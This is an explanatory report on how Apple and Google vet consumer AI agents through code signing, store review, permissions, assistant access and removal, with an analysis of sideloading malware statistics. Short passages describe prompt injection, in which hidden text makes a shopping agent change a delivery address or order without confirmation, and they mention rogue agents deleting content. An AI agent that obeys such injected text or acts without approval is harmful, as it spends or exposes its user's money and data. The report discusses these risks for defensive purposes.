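# Platform gatekeeping as a safety layer for consumer access to AI agents

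## What does it mean to vet AI agents at the level of the device?

Platform gatekeeping is the control that the maker of a device or its operating system has over the software people run on it. Apple reviews almost every app that reaches an iPhone, and Google does something similar for Android phones, though there are more ways around its review. According to Scott Morton (2026) in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the two companies supply the operating systems on nearly all the mobile devices Europeans use. A rule that either company adopts therefore affects a very large number of people at once.

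Both companies designed their checks for ordinary apps, such as games and banking apps. The same checks must now also cover consumer AI agents, which are AI services that carry out tasks for an individual, such as sending email, buying goods or operating other apps. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's, because an agent with access to a supermarket account can spend its user's money. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to everyone on its Plus plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes everyday uses such as noticing an increase in an internet bill and starting a refund request once the user approves.

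A platform gatekeeper is a company, chiefly Apple or Google, that controls which software people can install on a device or what that software may do. A vetted AI service is one that a gatekeeper or an independent certifier has checked and approved, either for the whole device or for sensitive functions on it. These checks vary widely in how much they establish. For example, Apple notarizes Mac software that developers distribute outside its store. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, notarization proves that Apple received a copy of the code and found no known malware in it. It doesn't show that an agent will spend money sensibly.

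How much misuse a gatekeeper could prevent by limiting devices to vetted AI services depends first on what it can observe and stop.

### A grocery order, from request to payment

Suppose someone with a recent Android phone wants ingredients for a taco night for four, an example from Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*. The user says "Hey Google", which a dedicated chip in the phone detects, and the phone starts Gemini, Google's assistant. If the user has linked a suitable shopping service, Gemini orders through it. Otherwise Gemini uses what Google calls screen automation, operating the supermarket's app as a person would, by looking at the screen and tapping. In mid-2026 screen automation was a beta feature for adults in the United States and South Korea on a few Pixel and Samsung phones, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

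Google's developer guide *Android Computer Control* describes how an assistant can operate another app, such as a supermarket's. The assistant asks Android for a session and names up to six apps it wants to operate. The first time it wants to use the supermarket's app, Android itself shows the user a permission dialog. Android then runs the app on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes a screenshot, works out what to do next, sends a tap, a swipe or some text, and repeats the cycle until the groceries are in the cart. The supermarket does not have to change its app.

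Google designed Gemini to hand control back to the user when a task requires a password or card details, or when a transaction is ready to complete. A food order, for example, stays in the cart unless the user pays for it. Google also warns that these safeguards do not guarantee protection, and that users are responsible for whatever Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

### Five places where the platform can step in

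Before any of this happens, the assistant and the supermarket's app have to get onto the phone, and the platform's owner can first refuse them at **installation and code signing**. A developer signs an app cryptographically, and the device checks the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the code. On an iPhone, all executable code must be signed with a certificate from Apple, so an unsigned shopping agent does not run. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the company verifies each developer's real-world identity before issuing a certificate.

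The next step is **store review**, the automatic and human checks a store makes before and after it publishes an app. Outside the EU, every iPhone app must pass both kinds, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. Reviewers examine the app the developer submitted, which for an agent may be little more than an interface to a model on the developer's servers.

Once an app is installed, its **permissions** limit what it can do. These are rights the operating system grants, such as reading the screen or controlling other apps. The iPhone keeps each outside developer's app in a "sandbox" with its own storage. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, such an app can reach information beyond its own only through services that Apple provides. An independent agent therefore cannot get into the supermarket app's cart unless Apple builds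 a way in. Android has one, called Computer Control, which is guarded by a privileged permission. Google makes it available to assistants that the phone's manufacturer preloaded, so a rival agent that the user downloads later cannot fill the cart by this route.

**Access to assistant functions**, such as the wake word and a long press on the home button, determines how convenient an agent is to use. On Android, the long press opens Google's own tools and gives them access to what is on the screen. An agent without these functions still works, but its user has to find the app first. Regulators have begun to reduce platforms' control over this access. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes a decision of 16 July 2026 that orders Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services, most of them by August 2027. Google may restrict five of these features,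 including screen automation, to services that meet security and privacy standards, and independent third parties will certify services alongside Google. The wake word is not among the five, so a rival assistant in Europe could respond to its own wake word without certification but would still need certification to fill a shopping cart through screen automation.

Finally, platforms can **remove apps after release**. A store can delist an app, which stops new downloads, and the platform's owner can revoke a developer's certificate. Removal can come late. According to MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps*, Apple took down a rewards app called Freecash in April 2026, after it had harvested users' data for months and climbed to second place in the US chart.

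How many of these controls the owner really holds varies a great deal by device.

| | iPhone | Android phone | Personal computer (Mac) | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and signing | Apple's certificate is compulsory | Google Play is the usual source, but users can sideload | Notarization is the default, and users can override it | Nothing to install |
| Store review | Compulsory outside the EU | Covers Google Play apps | Covers Mac App Store apps | None |
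| Permissions | Apple decides | Google and the phone maker decide | Strict for App Store apps, looser for others | The browser asks about such things as the camera |
| Assistant functions | Apple decides | Google and the phone maker decide, with EU limits from 2027 | Apple controls its own assistant, and others can run beside it | None |
| Removal | Delisting and revocation | Delisting, plus a malware scanner on the phone | Revocation and malware removal | The browser may block a dangerous site |

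Apple holds all five on the iPhone, though it has less control over installation in the EU, where users can get apps from other marketplaces and from authorised developers' websites. On Android the firm controls are permissions and assistant functions. Apps can be sideloaded, meaning installed from outside the device's official store, which bypasses store review. To regain some control, Google is adding developer verification, which requires developers to prove their identity before their apps install normally on certified phones. A Mac has versions of the same controls, but they work mostly as defaults. Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection* includes instructions for opening an app that the company has not notarized, and the owner can turn the check off completely. On the open web, Apple and Google control almost nothing beyond the browser itself.

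### Agents that run on someone else's computer

The taco order above was placed by a device-side agent, meaning one that runs on the phone. Many of the best-known agents are server-side. The software that browses, clicks and buys runs on a computer in the provider's data centre, and the phone only displays the conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that acts through a remote browser. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each Dot has its own cloud computer. Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, also has one. Google offers both a server-side agent, Gemini Agent, which works in a live web browser, and screen automation that runs on the phone.

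If a user gives the grocery order to a Dot, most of the phone's controls no longer apply. The Dot can sign in to the supermarket's website with a stored password. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that subscribers in the United States can also complete purchases inside ChatGPT, with their approval, through a feature called Wallet. Android shows no permission dialog because nothing is operating an app on the phone. Apple or Google could still reject the ChatGPT app, delist it or deny it a wake word. But neither could inspect the cart, and the user could continue in a browser or through the workplace chat program Slack, where Riley notes that Dots also take messages.

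The provider runs the checks that do apply to such an order. OpenAI automatically reviews any action that could touch a user's accounts, and a monitoring system can pause or stop an agent. The distinction between device-side and server-side agents is not absolute, because a Dot can also work directly on its owner's laptop, with permission, and the laptop's own controls then apply again.

### Three kinds of harm

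Agents can do damage in different ways, and a measure that works against one may be useless against another. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), released with Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, distinguishes risks by whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned".

A *malicious or hijacked agent* harms its own user. Its developer may have written it to steal, like a fake shopping assistant that copies card numbers. Or a legitimate agent may fall to prompt injection, text hidden in content the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Google warns that in a grocery order, such text could change the delivery address or place the order without confirmation. OpenAI's scheme covers hostile websites but not hostile developers, since OpenAI was the developer. A gatekeeper that admits software from thousands of companies must account for hostile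 developers too.

An agent can make a *costly mistake* without anyone acting maliciously, for example by ordering ten bags of onions or buying something when it should have asked first. OpenAI ran the Operator model without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling tasks it expected from users, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food delivery. Making the agent ask for confirmation before consequential steps cut the risk by roughly 90%. The test used a model from early 2025, and today's agents are far more capable, so the results are more useful as examples of what goes wrong than as a current error rate.

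In *misuse against others*, the agent does what its user wants and harms someone else. The user might run a scam, impersonate a real person or buy groceries with stolen cards. OpenAI bans such uses and trained Operator to refuse them. In the company's internal tests, Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activity.

Harm to users and misuse by users are kept apart because users have different incentives in each case. Someone who might be robbed by an agent or harmed by its mistakes has good reason to welcome a check on the device, but a scammer has good reason to find a device without one.

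### The case for gatekeeping and the case against

The case for gatekeeping is that the platform's owner can do things nobody else can. It can tie each piece of software to a named developer, which Apple argues deters people from writing malicious apps. It can enforce a rule once for everybody. Supporters of US proposals to check children's ages in app stores make this argument, according to *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), because children easily get round separate checks in many apps, whereas the store is a single point of enforcement. The owner can also remove an app after release, or threaten to. In January 2026 Apple privately warned xAI that it would remove the Grok app unless the chatbot stopped producing sexualized deepfakes. Above all, most people cannot read an agent's code or tell a reasonable request for permission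 from a dangerous one, and a child or a confused elderly parent is even less able to. Apple's *App security overview* maintains that distribution outside its store brings more malware, fraud and scams even with safeguards in place. If that is right for apps that only hold data, it should matter more for agents that can spend money and send messages in their user's name.

Critics say that the people a gatekeeper most needs to stop can most easily avoid it. A blocked user can open a server-side agent in a browser, switch off the checks on a laptop, or run an open-weight model, which anybody can download and use without its maker's supervision. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology-industry coalition, told Stokel-Walker that age-based bans would fail as Prohibition did. The company doing the vetting also sells its own assistant. Scott Morton argues that Google kept Android's most useful functions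 for Gemini, and that a rival without those functions has no other way to reach users, because people generally carry a single phone. The rival then looks like a worse product because it lacks access, and any security rule that keeps it out also benefits the gatekeeper's business. Vetting also limits users who understand the risk and would accept it. In March 2026 Apple began blocking updates to some popular apps that let people build software by describing it, because its rules forbid apps to run code that changes what they or other apps do, so iPhone users could not get the new versions.

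## What rules do Apple and Google apply to AI agents now?

In March 2026, Apple stopped the app-building tools under rule 2.5.2 of its *App Review Guidelines*, a long-standing rule that reviewers apply to every app submitted to the App Store. The guidelines have no separate section on agents, so a company that wants to put an agent on an iPhone has to work out how several rules, most of them meant for other kinds of software, apply to its product.

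### Code, data and other companies' apps

Apple's rule 2.5.2 requires an app to be "self-contained", meaning that the package the developer submits contains everything the app needs to work. The app may not read or write data outside the storage area the iPhone sets aside for it. It also may not download or run code that adds or changes features, in itself or in another app. Apple makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, as long as users can see and edit all the code.

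The ban on new code protects Apple's review process. Reviewers examine one version of an app, and their approval would mean little if the app could fetch different instructions the next day. The rule is hard to apply to agents because many of them work by writing code. An agent asked to total a year's receipts may write a short program, run it and delete it. Reviewers cannot have seen that program, because it did not exist when Apple approved the app. Whether it changes the app's "features or functionality" is open to interpretation. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), Apple's licence agreement with developers lets an app download code that "does not change the primary purpose" of the app. The rule hardly applies to an agent that runs its code in the provider's data centre and sends only the result to the phone.

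The operating system's sandbox also enforces the ban on apps accessing anything outside their own storage. If a reviewer missed an agent that tried to read another app's files, the sandbox would still stop it.

Apple's rule on personal data, 5.1.2(i), is the one that mentions AI by name. Developers must tell users where they will share personal data, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. 9to5Mac listed the mention of AI among the clarifications in an earlier revision of the guidelines. A travel app must ask before it passes passport details to a model run by another company. A company that runs its own model still needs permission to use personal data, but the third-party clause affects it less than it affects a small developer who rents a model. The rule covers only consent, and sets no standard for what the model may do with the data afterwards or how well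 it resists prompt injection.

Some less obvious rules could matter more to an agent's daily work:

- An app may not contact people in the user's address book except at the user's explicit initiative, one person at a time, and it must first show how the message will look. An agent that answered a user's friends unprompted would have trouble meeting that.
- An app that uses another company's service needs permission under that service's terms, and Apple can ask for proof. A shopping agent therefore depends on the supermarket's terms as well as Apple's.
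- An app may offer chatbots and plug-ins that are not part of the package Apple reviewed, but its developer answers for all of them and must get the user's consent each time before sharing data with one.
- An app may not display other developers' plug-ins in an interface similar to the App Store. This would make it hard to run a shop inside an iPhone app for agent skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities.

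The first two rules described above, 2.5.2 and 5.1.2, still apply to developers who distribute outside the App Store, because Apple marks them as guidelines that also apply to notarization. The rules on other companies' services and on store-like catalogues do not carry this mark. To developers who find none of this suitable, Apple recommends "the open Internet", which on an iPhone means a website in the browser.

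Apple has revised the guidelines at least twice since the February 2026 version without changing 2.5.2 or the clause on third-party AI. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, compared the June revision with its predecessor sentence by sentence and found 15 modified sentences and nine new ones, none in either rule. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) dates the October revision to the 16th. That revision dealt mainly with apps that create fake nude images and apps that hide features from reviewers, and Apple's own list of the changes does not include either rule.

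### The dispute over app-building tools

"Vibe coding" tools, which build apps, were the first large group of products to run into rule 2.5.2 for the same reason agents do. They produce working software after the review is over.

The Information reported in March that Apple was holding back updates to two AI app builders, Replit and Vibecode, until their makers changed how they worked. According to MacRumors, Replit showed each finished app in a web page embedded in its own app, and Apple appeared to object to that. Replit expected approval if it opened the finished app in an external browser instead. The change would make little difference to the user, since the same web page runs on the same phone, but it would matter more to Apple because Replit's app would no longer host software that nobody had reviewed.

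Apple's condition for Vibecode is harder to explain as a safety measure. The review team indicated that it would probably approve updates if Vibecode removed the ability to generate software for Apple devices. But such software would still have to go through Apple's review before it could appear in the App Store.

*Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026), a blog post that collects coverage of the dispute, describes how a third tool, Anything, fared worse. Anything launched on the iPhone in November 2025, and its co-founder Dhruv Amin says people have used it to publish thousands of apps in the App Store. Apple began blocking its updates in December. Amin then submitted a version that showed previews in a web browser, much the same change that Apple was reportedly ready to accept from Replit. Apple blocked that version too and removed the app on 26 March, citing rule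 2.5.2.

Apple responded that it has no rule against vibe coding, that its guidelines keep users safe, and that it had stayed in contact with the developer about the violations. The blog post's author questioned why Apple was blocking updates, since it should have rejected the apps themselves if they had always broken a long-standing rule. Critics also objected that Apple had reportedly left similar tools alone, including Vercel's v0.

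The second objection concerned Apple's motive. These tools compete with Xcode, Apple's programming software, and people can use them to make apps that never pass through the App Store or earn Apple a commission. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates* took the view that Apple was acting against potential competition. There is little evidence of commercial damage. Replit's app slipped from first to third place among free developer tools, and the company blamed this only partly on the missing updates. The uneven treatment is better evidence against Apple, because developers get little guidance about what is safe to build when a rule depends on who reviews the app, but it doesn't establish that Apple acted to protect its revenue.

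iPhone users could still do the same thing despite the block. One commenter on the blog post pointed out that they could open Lovable, another such tool, as a web app.

In the spring, The Information reported that Apple was designing a way to admit apps with agents and AI coding while keeping its security and privacy standards. According to MacRumors' account of the report, Apple wanted to avoid the problems people had had with rogue agents, such as deleted content. No details of the system were available. In June, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said that developers were making well over 1,000 submissions to the App Store every hour (Mendes, 2026, *Apple tightens App Store rules against apps that ‘do not add value’*). Apple revised its guidelines that week to target low-value apps. Rule 2.5.2 has not changed since then, so whether an agent may write and run code on the phone still depends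 on how Apple interprets the rule in each case.

### Actions that Siri may call

Apple offers developers an approved way to take part in agent-like tasks, through a framework called App Intents. The developer of a restaurant app, for example, declares in the app's code an action such as booking a table, along with the details it requires, such as the date and the number of people. The developer can also declare content, such as the restaurants themselves. When the user asks for a table for four on Friday, Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, matches the request to the declared action and supplies the details, and the app's own code makes the booking. Siri AI doesn't have to navigate the app's screens, as it would with screen automation, and through App Intents it can do only what the developer has declared.

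Until November 2026, Siri AI could act inside other companies' apps only when a task fitted one of Apple's templates, which covered 13 areas such as mail, maps and calendars. On 3 November Apple released a preview that lets any developer add custom actions. Developers don't need a new entitlement, a special right that Apple grants to an app (Rijo, 2026, *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers*). They can also write what Apple calls skills, which teach Siri AI to combine several actions to meet a complex request.

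For now, the preview is for testing. According to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, App Store submissions will open in spring 2027, and Apple has yet to publish the terms and usage policies. Under Apple's existing rules for older Siri features, an app may offer only actions that people would expect from its stated purpose, and it may not insert advertising between a request and its fulfilment. Apple does not offer Siri AI to children under 13, or on iPhones and iPads in the EU, where it says it is looking for "a path forward" with the authorities.

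Declared actions have a safety advantage because a reviewer can check the list before the app goes on sale, whereas nobody can list in advance everything an agent might tap on a screen. But Apple's design also gives Apple control, because the features that call the actions are its own, such as Siri, the Spotlight search tool and the Shortcuts app. If a supermarket declares an action for adding food to a cart, Siri AI can use it, but the ChatGPT app has no equivalent access. ChatGPT can write text and generate images inside Siri. In the spring, according to MacRumors, it still could not read the user's email or other personal information from there, and customers rarely used it. Apple was planning to let users choose among several chatbots.

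Some developers have hesitated to take part because they expect Apple to charge for it eventually. Apple told some of them that it did not plan to take commissions at first but might later. It also held talks with the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which did not want to end up paying fees.

The Mac is more open, and Apple has begun to treat that as a problem. A Mac user can grant an app Full Disk Access, which is intended for backup software and exposes files, mail, messages and browsing history. Apple has announced that it will add controls that let people grant this access only through "very explicit user action". It cited AI agents as a reason, because the risks of such access grow as agents become more capable and autonomous.

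### The reported store for agents

Apple may go further and open an App Store for AI agents. On 6 December 2026, Mark Gurman reported in the Bloomberg newsletter Power On that the company had discussed one internally. Apple has not announced such a store or given a date for one, as Cross (2026) notes in *Apple Considers Dedicated App Store for Agentic AI*.

In one version of the idea, downloading an iPhone app would automatically install an agent from the same developer, which Siri could then use. MacDailyNews' *Apple weighs App Store for AI agents to protect core business* (2026) compares this to iMessage extensions, the small add-ons that come with some apps. The arrangement would preserve the existing App Store model. According to MacRumors' *Apple Weighs an App Store for AI Agents* (2026), Gurman sees this as its weakness and argues that Apple is stuck in old ways of thinking about software.

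The arrangement would have some appeal for vetting because Apple would already have checked each developer's identity, and reviewers could examine the agent together with its app. The arrangement would suit a bank or an airline better than a company such as OpenAI, whose agent is meant to work across many services. Nothing in the reports indicates that a companion agent could operate another company's app.

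### Google's rules and the functions it keeps for Gemini

Google's store rules also deal more with what an app contains than with what an agent does. Since early 2024, Google Play has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. This helps with a chatbot that produces abuse but does little about an agent that orders the wrong groceries. Google has traditionally been less strict than Apple about new code. Apps from Google Play may not download compiled code from elsewhere, but they may run interpreted code, such as the JavaScript in a web page, if it doesn't break other policies.

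The more important rule for agents concerns Android's accessibility interface. Google built it for tools such as screen readers for blind people, and an app with this permission can read the screen and press buttons in other apps. An agent could use it to do much of what Gemini does with screen automation, but an app designed to steal could use it too. Google Play has therefore required developers who want it for other purposes to declare the use to Google and get the user's clear consent. An autonomous shopping agent is very different from a screen reader, so its developer cannot count on approval. These rules change often. University of Washington's *Apple Developer announcements*, which also covers Google Play, lists policy announcements of 15 July and 29 October 2026, either of which may have changed the details.

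Google has two cleaner channels but has kept ordinary downloaded agents out of both. The first, Computer Control, is restricted to preloaded assistants. The second, AppFunctions, resembles Apple's App Intents. An app declares functions, such as creating a note, and an assistant with the right permission calls them. Google lets only Gemini call these functions, as Apple does with Siri. The EU's order will loosen Google's control over screen automation in Europe.

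Users can still sideload an outside agent on Android, which they cannot do on most iPhones. Google Play's policies do not apply to sideloaded apps, so the agent can ask for the accessibility permission without Google Play's approval. Google's developer verification will identify the agent's developer but will not review how the agent behaves.

The table compares what an agent from an outside company can do on each kind of phone in December 2026.

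| An outside agent wants to | iPhone | Android phone |
|---|---|---|
| Reach users through the official store | Yes, after app review | Yes, after app review |
| Reach users another way | Only in some markets, such as the EU and Japan, after notarization | Yes, by sideloading |
| Work from its own servers or a website | Yes | Yes |
| Run new code that changes the app's features | No, except in limited cases for teaching apps | Interpreted code only, within Google Play's other policies |
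| Operate another app through the screen | No | Not through Computer Control unless preloaded; the accessibility interface needs the user's consent and, on Google Play, an accepted purpose |
| Call functions that other apps declare | No, Apple's own features do the calling | No, Google reserves this for Gemini |
| Offer its own actions to the platform's assistant | In testing, with store submissions due in spring 2027; not on iPhones in the EU | Yes, if Gemini supports the service |

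## How much more malware comes from outside the official stores?

Android users can still sideload an agent that Google Play has rejected. Google wants fewer people to do this, and the evidence it cites most often compares the risk of malware inside and outside its store. In its report on 2018, Google found harmful apps about eight times as often on phones that installed software from outside its store as on phones that didn't. In 2025 it claimed there was over 50 times more malware outside the store, and in March 2026 it raised the figure to over 90.

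These figures don't establish that the danger has grown tenfold, because Google measured the first one per phone and didn't explain what it had counted when it published the other two. Independent researchers have found ratios from about two to about 19, depending on what they compared.

Most of this malware is ordinary software that steals bank logins, signs people up to paid text services or clicks on adverts in the background. These rates are therefore relevant to agents written to steal, but not to mistakes made by legitimate agents.

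### Eight times or 23 times, in the same year

The oldest and best-documented figure comes from Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019), which draws on scans by Play Protect, the malware scanner built into Android. Google counts what it terms potentially harmful applications, such as trojans, spyware and phishing apps. In 2018, 0.08% of phones that used only Google Play had at least one such app installed, compared with 0.68% of phones that also installed apps from elsewhere. The second rate is 8.5 times the first, which Google gives as eight times. In its five largest national markets, the ratio ranged from seven to 11.

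The same report also found that 0.04% of app installs from Google Play in 2018 were harmful, compared with 0.92% of installs from elsewhere, a rate 23 times as high. This ratio differs from the per-phone ratio because many phones that sideload apps also use Google Play, so the per-phone rate combines both sources, while the per-install rate separates them.

Google charted both measures for three years. The ratios below come from its rounded percentages, so they are approximate.

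| | Phones using only Google Play | Phones also using other sources | Ratio | Installs from Google Play | Installs from elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.05% | 0.74% | 15 | 0.04% | 3.32% | 83 |
| 2017 | 0.08% | 0.80% | 10 | 0.02% | 1.48% | 74 |
| 2018 | 0.08% | 0.68% | 8.5 | 0.04% | 0.92% | 23 |

Much of the fall in the last column, from 74 to 23, comes from a change of definition. In 2018 Google began counting click fraud, in which an app secretly clicks on adverts, as harmful. Click fraud made up more than half of the harmful installs on Google Play but only 13% of those from elsewhere. Without it, the 2018 rates would be 0.017% and about 0.80%, and the ratio would be 47. Google said that some of these apps may harm advertising networks but not users, so whether to include them depends on whom the store is meant to protect.

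### Fifty times, then 90

In March 2025, Suzanne Frey, the Google vice-president in charge of trust for Android and its store, reported over 50 times more Android malware from "Internet-sideloaded sources", such as browsers and messaging apps, than on Google Play (Frey, 2025, *Strengthening our app ecosystem*). Frey repeated the figure that August in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, the post that announced developer verification. Forsythe (2026) raised it to over 90 times in *Android developer verification*, the post that opened verification to all developers.

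None of the three posts specifies whether "fifty times more malware" refers to distinct malicious apps, harmful installs, or the share of installs that are harmful. Critics of developer verification have complained that they cannot see the analysis.

Google also counts distinct apps, and reports that Play Protect found more than 13 million new malicious apps from outside the store in 2024 and more than 27 million in 2025. Criminals can produce many variants of one app to get past scanners, and each variant may count as new even if it reaches only one phone. A ratio of such counts could therefore be very high without much change in anyone's chance of infection.

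If Google instead compared shares of installs, a ratio of 90 is unremarkable, because its own rates for 2016 already give about 83. The ratio could also have risen because Google Play improved. If the store had halved its rate of harmful installs while nothing changed elsewhere, the ratio would have doubled without sideloaders being any worse off. The wording also changed between the posts. Google uses "internet-sideloading" for installs through browsers, messaging apps and file managers, which leaves out rival app stores. Forsythe wrote only of "sideloaded sources", which might include those stores.

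Google used to publish the numbers needed to answer this question. When it launched a public page in November 2018 showing the rates of devices with harmful apps, the chart had two lines, one of them for phones that used only Google Play (Google, 2018). The current page, *Android ecosystem security*, charts only phones with harmful apps that came from Google Play, on an axis that ends in 2024, so outsiders can no longer use it to update the eight-times figure.

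In its review of 2024, Google reported that over 95% of installs of the major malware families associated with financial fraud came from internet sideloading. This is a share of harmful installs, so it doesn't measure the risk to someone who sideloads. It is still more useful than broader malware figures because it covers apps that take people's money, the closest existing equivalent to a malicious shopping agent. The data are Google's own, and Google chose which malware families to include.

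### What other researchers found

The best independent evidence on how harmful apps reach phones is from 2019. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used logs from 12 million Android phones whose owners ran a large vendor's antivirus software and had agreed to share data. Whenever the software checked an app, it could record which other app, such as a store or browser, had installed it. The researchers could confirm the installer for 412 million installs.

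Kotzias and colleagues looked for "unwanted" apps, which included malware and lesser nuisances such as aggressive adware. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged it. Over four months, 18.3% of the phones encountered at least one unwanted app, and 11.2% encountered malware. Google's 2018 figure for all Android phones was 0.45%. The gap is partly due to method, since Google counted apps present at a scan and the study counted every encounter during the four months. Google also decided for itself which apps were harmful, while the study relied on the judgments of several security companies.

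| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of the different app files it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Opened by hand with a package installer | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Restored from a backup or old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Software from the phone maker or network | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
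| Browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play had the lowest rate of unwanted apps of any large source, but it still delivered two-thirds of them because it accounted for most installs. Kotzias and colleagues describe other app stores as five times riskier, based on the rates in the last column (3.2% against 0.6%), which counts each app file once, however many people installed it. Other stores accounted for 5.7% of all installs and 10.4% of unwanted ones, so an install from them was only about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. The same calculation gives about 19 times for apps that people opened by hand, the nearest match to ordinary sideloading.

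Sources outside Google Play also differ widely. Amazon's store had an unwanted rate of 0.7%, practically the same as Google's, and phone maker Vivo's had 0.9%. Huawei's had 11.7% and the Iranian store Bazaar had 10.5%. By Google's definition, a phone owner who used only Amazon's store was sideloading, but they ran about the same risk as a Google Play customer.

Markets for modified apps are at the riskier end. These apps are copies that someone other than the developer has altered, usually to unlock paid features or give a player unlimited money in a game. In *ModZoo*, Saavedra, Dutta and colleagues (2024) downloaded about 146,000 files from 13 of the most popular of these markets between September and December 2022. They matched most of the files with the versions on Google Play and looked up both groups on VirusTotal, counting a file as malicious if roughly a tenth of the scanners flagged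 it.

Among files with altered code, 8.59% were malicious, about ten times the 0.93% rate among the Google Play counterparts that were still available. This compares the riskiest part of one catalogue with the cleanest part of the other. By March 2023, 13% of the Google Play counterparts were no longer in the store, and 6.72% of those were malicious. Across all files in both groups, the rates are 6.82% and 1.70%, a ratio of four. The tenfold difference is a fair figure for someone choosing today between a modified app and the official one, while the fourfold difference is fairer for judging what Google Play had let in over the years.

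Only 0.51% of the files from these markets with unchanged code were malicious, so the danger came more from the alterations than from the markets themselves. But customers could hardly tell which files had been altered. At Androeed, one of the markets, only 6.5% of the files presented as unmodified were identical to Google's version. The study counts every file equally, regardless of how many people downloaded it, so it measures the share of available files that are malicious, not how many people download them.

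### The iPhone figures

The evidence for iPhones is thinner. Apple's *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps*, a paper arguing against sideloading, reports 15 to 47 times as many malware infections on Android as on iPhones over a four-year period. This comparison can't show what would happen if iPhone users could install apps from anywhere. Android phones and iPhones also differ in their owners, prices and security update schedules, and the Android total includes malware that came through Google Play or was preinstalled.

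A direct comparison would look at malware on iPhones that use only the App Store and on iPhones that also use other sources. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), a study of parental-control apps, notes that sideloading is far less common on iPhones than on Android, so the second group has been small. Alternative marketplaces in the EU and Japan could enlarge it over time. Outsiders would still struggle to measure malware on either group of phones, because the iPhone's sandbox stops an antivirus app from scanning other apps.

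### Who is counting

Everyone who produces these numbers, except perhaps the academics, has an interest in what they show. Google and Apple benefit from figures that make alternatives to their stores look dangerous, and Google published its two latest ratios while defending a new restriction on developers. Antivirus companies sell protection, so a high overall infection rate suits them. NortonLifeLock employed two of the three researchers behind the Kotzias study, but the findings don't consistently favour Norton or Google, since the study found that Google Play was the main source of unwanted apps and also had the best defences.

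A company's figures depend as much on which phones it can observe as on its interests. Play Protect runs on phones with Google's services, which leaves out most phones in China. The Kotzias data come from people who had installed antivirus software, and Kotzias and colleagues suspect that phones without it do somewhat worse. Both groups of phones had a scanner running, so the rates describe sideloading with some protection. Play Protect stopped 73% of harmful installs from outside the store in 2018. When a user ignored its warning and installed the app anyway, Google left that install out of its count of infected phones, which makes sideloading look safer than it was.

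### Why the ratio overstates what a ban would do

Even if the eight-times figure is right, it compares two groups of people who differ in more than where they get their apps. Someone who looks for a free copy of a paid game is probably less cautious in general, and might install a dubious imitation from Google Play if it were the only store. Kotzias and colleagues suspect that some people who install apps by hand know that scanners flag that kind of app and want it anyway. In the United States, eight of the ten most common harmful apps in 2018 were tools that users had chosen or apps with little direct effect on the user.

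The share of phones with a harmful app also varied by Android version. In 2018, it was 0.65% on Android 5 and 0.18% on Android 9. If sideloaders tend to own older phones, some of their extra risk comes from the age of the phone. Google did not publish a comparison that adjusted for this.

Malware sometimes sideloaded other apps itself. The Chamois family came preinstalled on phones from manufacturers that had not scanned their software carefully, and it downloaded more harmful apps in the background. Google blamed Chamois for the spread of backdoors, then the largest category of harmful apps outside its store. Owners of these phones might never have sideloaded anything on purpose, so stopping people from choosing unofficial apps would not have helped them. Google had begun to require checks on the software manufacturers put on new phones, which might have helped.

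These points make the true effect smaller than the ratio, but not zero. A person who wants a hacked version of Spotify can't get it from Google Play, and may go without it and be safer. The 0.51% rate for unaltered files suggests that a good part of the danger comes from a kind of software the official store doesn't carry.

### A hundred million phones

A worked example shows how much depends on these unknowns. It assumes that 10% of 100 million phones sideload. If the 90 million that don't are infected at Google's 2018 rate of 0.08%, that gives 72,000 infected phones. If the 10 million that do are infected eight times as often, at 0.64%, that gives another 64,000. More than half of the 136,000 infected phones would then belong to people who install apps only from the official store.

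Sideloaders face eight times the ordinary risk, but moving them all to Google Play would cut the total by less than half. If their extra risk came entirely from where they got their apps, they would then face the ordinary rate, and the total would fall 41%, to 80,000. If they are careless people who would carry twice the ordinary risk even inside the store, it would fall 35%, to 88,000.

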